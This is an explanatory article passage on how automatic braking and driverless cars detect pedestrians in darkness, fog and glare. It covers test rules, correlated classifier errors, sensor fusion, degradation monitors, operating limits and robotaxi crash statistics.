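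These results are no reason to stop wearing reflective clothing, because it lets drivers see a person from much farther away, and automatic braking may fail even when the person isn't wearing it. Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, citing the foundation of the German automobile club ADAC, says that drivers can see a person in dark clothes from 25 metres, in light clothes from 40 metres and in reflective clothes from 140 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. Even an attentive driver would therefore see a person in dark clothes too late to stop, but would have 100 metres to spare if the clothes were reflective.

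### What US and European tests require

According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires most manufacturers to fit AEB that responds to vehicles and pedestrians, along with a collision warning, on all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds by 1 September 2029. The system must avoid a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year.

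IIHS had asked for the darkness requirement after its crash analysis. Its president, David Harkey, welcomed the final rule in May 2024 but told Carrier Management (2024) that the wait until 2029 was unnecessary. NHTSA had proposed a deadline of about three years, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose ‘Automatic Braking’ Rule* (2023). Advocates quoted in the article complained that the proposal would not necessarily protect cyclists.

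After the rule appeared, NHTSA received petitions to change it. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a test where an obstacle hides the pedestrian, but rejected the other requests. In a January 2025 notice with the same title, NHTSA delayed the amendments' effective date.

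The US government has also been slow to add pedestrian AEB to its consumer ratings. NHTSA had planned to do so for the 2026 model year but postponed the change to the 2027 model year at carmakers' request (Shepardson, 2025). The carmakers argued that the agency had not published the procedures for a separate test of how well a car's structure protects pedestrians in a crash.

Euro NCAP, Europe's main consumer rating programme, has included pedestrian tests at night since 2018. Its ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers want its stars. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which applies from January 2026 and reached version 1.2 in July. The main change is that cars must cope with more variation, through a wider range for each scenario and "robustness layers", which are controlled departures from the standard set-up. *Integrating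 Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains that the programme aims to reward systems that work consistently in realistic conditions as well as in an idealised test. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, examines how these departures affect what a car's sensors detect and track.

This approach answers part of Kidd and Spivey's criticism, because software designed around one dummy in one setting should lose points, but it can't cover every combination of conditions. Kidd and Spivey's 26 combinations took more than 50 runs per car, even with a rule for stopping early. Testing each of them at three speeds and in three kinds of weather would make 234 combinations, or 1,170 runs per car at five runs each.

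Weather is a particularly important gap. A car that stops for a dummy on a dark, clear track may still fail in fog or glare, the conditions at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving. Testers can't reproduce the same fog outdoors, which makes it hard to compare cars fairly. According to *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, a page from 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, ADAC avoided this problem by testing several new cars in an indoor weather hall, where operators can reproduce the same heavy rain and dense fog for each car.

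## Designing for conditions in which the classifier fails

No test programme can cover every combination of clothing, light and weather, so cars will meet some conditions in which their detectors fail. A detector whose mistakes are scattered across conditions is much safer than one that makes the same number of mistakes all in one condition.

### Scattered and clustered errors

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames. One missed frame rarely matters, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later. Ten in a row last a third of a second, during which a car at 90 km/h covers about eight metres. If the misses are independent, meaning that one miss makes the next no more likely, the probability of missing the pedestrian in ten frames out of ten is

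0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is effectively never.

Now suppose that the detector misses every pedestrian in glare and finds all the others, and that 1% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in glare. It still misses 1% of frames, but the probability that it misses ten in a row is now also 1%.

Over a million pedestrian encounters of ten frames each, the detector misses 100,000 frames whether its misses are independent or caused by glare. If the misses are independent, they affect about 96,000 pedestrians, nearly all of them for a single frame, and only about two people are missed in four or more frames. If glare causes the misses, 10,000 people are missed in all ten frames.

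Real failures usually fall between these extremes. If the detector missed 70% of frames in glare and 0.3% otherwise, the average would still be about 1%. Even if the misses within glare were independent of each other, the probability of ten in a row would be about

0.01 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.00028,

or one encounter in 3,500. A test that scores photographs one at a time and reports only the average can't distinguish any of these detectors from the others.

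Clustered errors are also harder for a supervising driver to handle. A detector that fails only in glare may work for weeks before its first failure, which gives the driver reason to relax. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the monotony of supervising partial automation can lead to attention fatigue and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Since every car of a model may run the same software, one foggy morning can cause the same failure in many cars across a city.

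A designer who knows which condition causes a classifier's errors can add a sensor that works in that condition, build a function that recognises it, or keep the system out of it, none of which is possible when errors occur at random.

### Adding a second sensor

The arithmetic for two sensors is much the same. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.01% of the time. More generally, if each sensor has a miss rate of p and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

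P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If each sensor has a miss rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises the joint miss rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for independent sensors. With a correlation of 1, the second sensor doesn't reduce the miss rate at all. A second sensor therefore needs to fail for different reasons from the first, which is why another ordinary camera is of little use in the dark.

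| Sensor | What it adds at night | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Measures distance and speed, and works through darkness, fog and glare | Gives a coarse picture, and struggles to separate a stopped car from a bridge or sign |
| Lidar | Measures the shape and position of objects in complete darkness | Fog, heavy rain and dust scatter its laser light |
| Thermal camera | Records the heat that people, animals and engines give off, without needing headlamps | Shows less contrast on hot nights, and can't see through an ordinary windscreen |

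Many car radars have largely ignored stationary objects, because otherwise a sign over the road could trigger the brakes. This might explain why radar did not prevent Teslas from hitting parked emergency vehicles, although nobody outside the company can confirm it. Different sensors can also fail together when the same software interprets their readings. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman in the dark, but the single program that interpreted their readings predicted her path wrongly.

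Extra sensors add to the price of a car, though less than they used to. Early lidars for self-driving cars cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while some recent ones sell for hundreds. Extra sensors also need cleaning, alignment and computing power, and someone has to decide what the car does when their readings conflict.

Suppose that each of two independent sensors misses 1% of pedestrians and also reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian misses only 0.01% of pedestrians but brakes for nothing in about 2% of empty scenes. A car that brakes only when both do brakes for nothing in just 0.01% of empty scenes but misses about 2% of pedestrians. Under either rule, adding the second sensor lowers one error rate and raises the other. To lower both, the software has to determine which sensor is more reliable in the current conditions.

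Elon Musk cites this difficulty as one reason to use cameras alone, arguing that when a car's radar and cameras disagree, its software can't determine which is right. Supporters add that people drive by sight, that road signs and signals were designed to be seen, and that cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car.

These points about cost and complexity are reasonable, but they do not address glare and darkness well. Disagreement between sensors is useful because it shows that at least one is wrong, so the car can slow down. A car with only cameras gets no such warning when all of them face the same low sun. The comparison with human eyes is not very reassuring either, because people also crash more at night.

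IIHS's tests of eight SUVs in the dark showed that better sensors don't guarantee better braking. Waymo's driverless taxis carry lidar, radar and cameras, and they have a good record at night. But they also differ from privately owned cars in their software and in where they drive, so we can't tell from that record how much the sensors contribute.

### Recognising a degraded image

The simplest methods of detecting degradation measure the image itself. Software can count completely white or black pixels, measure edge sharpness, or check whether one patch stays blurred while the scene moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. Other methods compare the camera's output with other data, such as a radar echo from a stretch of road where the camera system detects nothing.

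Microsoft introduced a check of this kind for faces in 2022. It flags problems with lighting, blur, head angle or anything covering the face before the software compares two photographs. Microsoft had found that poor images caused some of the errors first attributed to unfairness between groups, and it acknowledged that poor images can be more common in certain groups. The check works well where a person can take another photograph, which isn't possible with a car at 90 km/h.

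It is tempting to use the classifier's own confidence as the warning signal, and to raise an alarm when it falls. This often fails because of how a typical classifier calculates confidence. The network gives each label a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into values that add up to 1:

confidence in label i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives "car", "truck" and "traffic sign" raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for a clear photograph. Its confidence in "car" is about 99%. For an unfamiliar image, perhaps one full of glare, all three scores are 4 lower, at 2, −3 and −4. The confidence in "car" is still about 99%, even though the evidence for every label is much weaker, because the confidence formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

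A detector gives no confidence score for an object it misses. Suppose it reports four cars by day with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.52, an average of 0.69. At dusk, the two highest scores fall to 0.85 and 0.75, while the other two fall below the threshold of 0.5 and those cars disappear from the output. The remaining scores average 0.80, so a monitor that tracks average confidence would show an improvement even though the detector now misses half the cars.

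Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, whether or not people find it unusual. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases, so a car may not request help when it needs it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes this overconfidence as an unsolved problem.

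More thorough monitors check the classifier's raw scores, measure how far an image lies from the training images, or compare several separately trained networks. These methods help, but networks trained on the same daytime photographs may all make the same mistake at night, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

False alarms limit the usefulness of even a good monitor. If visibility were too poor in 50 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, a monitor that recognised 90% of those minutes and raised a false alarm in 1% of the others would raise 45 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Drivers will probably start to ignore alarms if two in three are wrong. Making the alarm less intrusive, as Tesla did, also has risks.

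A driverless car has no driver to warn, but it can slow down, stop or contact a remote assistant, a person in an office who responds to its requests for help. Koopman considers these assistants essential to current robotaxis. For this to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and give the right answer.

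Human backup can itself cause an error, as in a case from Austin, Texas, that Koopman (2026) recounts. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi came upon a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs active. The car sent a query to a remote assistant to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "no", and the car drove past. An event that leaves many cars needing help at once, such as a power cut, could also produce more queries than the assistants can answer.

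### Keeping the system out of difficult conditions

A manufacturer can also design its system not to operate where it performs badly. The operational design domain is the set of road, weather and light conditions in which an automated driving function is designed to work. Such a domain might include city streets by day and night but exclude freeways and snow.

Limits on where and when a car drives are easy to enforce, since a map and a clock are enough to keep it off freeways or restrict it to daylight. Limits on glare, fog and floodwater are harder because these can appear mid-journey, and the car must detect them to stay within its limits. An operational design domain that excludes dense fog therefore depends on the same degradation detection that might fail in fog. The company can sometimes intervene instead, as Waymo did when it suspended its Atlanta service because its robotaxis could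 not handle floods, according to Claims Journal (2026).

A list of permitted conditions can also miss combinations of ordinary ones. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor construction zones. Rain and yellow coats might each seem harmless when listed separately, but they tend to appear together.

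Keeping a system off the road can also lead to more crashes if the system is safer than human drivers. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that the company's cars were involved in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same streets at the same hours. The hours between 8 pm and 4 am accounted for 189 of that difference. If that estimate is right, restricting the cars to daytime would have lost about half of the reduction in crashes. The same restriction would be sensible for a system that can't see at night.

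The international standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera or a software crash, and defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. A camera blinded by glare can still be working as designed, so these hazards include most of the failures on dark or bright roads. Developers following ISO 21448 are expected to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known conditions, and search for unknown ones. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate for pedestrians at night.

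Passport offices restrict how faces are photographed. Since November 2016, the US State Department has refused passport photographs in which the applicant wears glasses, with a narrow exception for medical reasons. This keeps reflections and frames out of the stored picture. Travellers can still arrive at a border gate wearing glasses, though staff can ask them to take them off.

### Withdrawing gender classification

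Sometimes the best solution is to stop offering the classifier. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its face service would no longer infer gender, age, emotional state, smile, facial hair, hair or make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Activists and academics had criticised such tools for years as biased, unreliable or invasive (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*).

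Microsoft's main concern was misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. It did not cite errors caused by glasses, and it kept the function that detects whether a person wears them.

Some critics object to classifying gender from photographs at all. They argue that better training data can't solve the problem, because a photograph doesn't record gender identity. A classifier that agreed with the annotators every time would still mislabel people whose identity differs from their appearance.

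The objection is convincing where a system treats its answer as the person's gender, for instance to decide who may enter a room. It is weaker where the user wants to know how someone looks. Microsoft kept the functions for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, who may want the same impression a sighted stranger would get. Researchers also use perceived gender to check whether a dataset represents men and women fairly. Errors tied to a condition still matter in these uses. For example, a classifier that labels women with glasses "male" would undercount those women, and researchers would miss the gap they were checking for.

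European law leaves most gender classification legal. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, but it doesn't list gender. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets, which developers may need to do to check for bias.

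The Act also has a "high-risk" category, which permits a system but imposes extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) put biometric categorisation in this category when a system infers characteristics protected by Article 9(1) of the EU's data protection law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft does not count assigning a customer an age or gender, because Article 9(1) covers neither. Data protection and discrimination law still apply.

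### Many rare hazards and total crash rates

A car can't opt out of detecting pedestrians, so its developers have to decide when it is safe enough. Koopman (2018) argues that rare hazards make it hard to establish safety by driving the car and fixing whatever goes wrong, and compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

- One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all.
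- The other faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only 1% of them. After the engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

A road worker in reflective strips beside a flashing ambulance on a wet night might be a rare hazard in this sense, though night alone is too common to be one. There are many such combinations. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that anyone who bases a safety argument on fixing problems after near misses has to consider whether several edge cases could occur together.

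The obvious reply is that a total crash rate already counts rare hazards as often as they cause crashes. Koopman's two cars have the same rate, and a person hit by a car is no better off because the cause was common. If driverless cars have a total crash rate well below that of human drivers, replacing those drivers should prevent injuries. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association similarly complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

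The best independent figures come from *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). The researchers read reports of crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

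Forty-one percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. TechSpot presents this as unexpected because some of the cars' sensors don't need visible light. But Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't give the relative risk, because they had no data on miles driven in each lighting condition. A fleet that drives more at night will have a larger share of its crashes at night.

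Their counts allow a rough check. Waymo had 26 crashes in the dark, or 0.52 per million miles driven at any hour, which is about half the human rate of roughly 1.09. Waymo says its cars do proportionally more of their driving overnight than human drivers do, so its crash rate per mile of night driving was probably an even smaller fraction of the human rate.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimated Waymo's crash rates by hour in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was significantly lower than the human rate in every period they examined, including midnight to 4 am. Overall, it was 82% lower than the rate for people driving in the same places at the same times. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports are public and the IIHS results are consistent with theirs.

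This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver at night, but weaker evidence about how well they see in the dark, because drunk and tired drivers raise the human crash rate after midnight. A car could see worse at night than by day and still crash much less often than they do.

The totals also provide little evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three. Waymo accepts that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

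An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Koopman (2024) points out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district, and asks whether an uneven distribution of risk is acceptable. More driving there might explain the number, but a citywide crash rate couldn't show whether it does.

So far, the crash data suggest that rare hazards don't cancel out the benefit of Waymo's cars. They don't refute Koopman's narrower claim that the software can't yet handle those hazards alone, since the cars had help from remote assistants and drove only in the limited conditions they were designed for. The results may not carry over to new cities, other companies or cars with fewer sensors.

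Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its driverless mileage by month and location. If companies also had to report how many of those miles were in darkness, fog or glare, researchers could directly calculate a crash rate for each condition.
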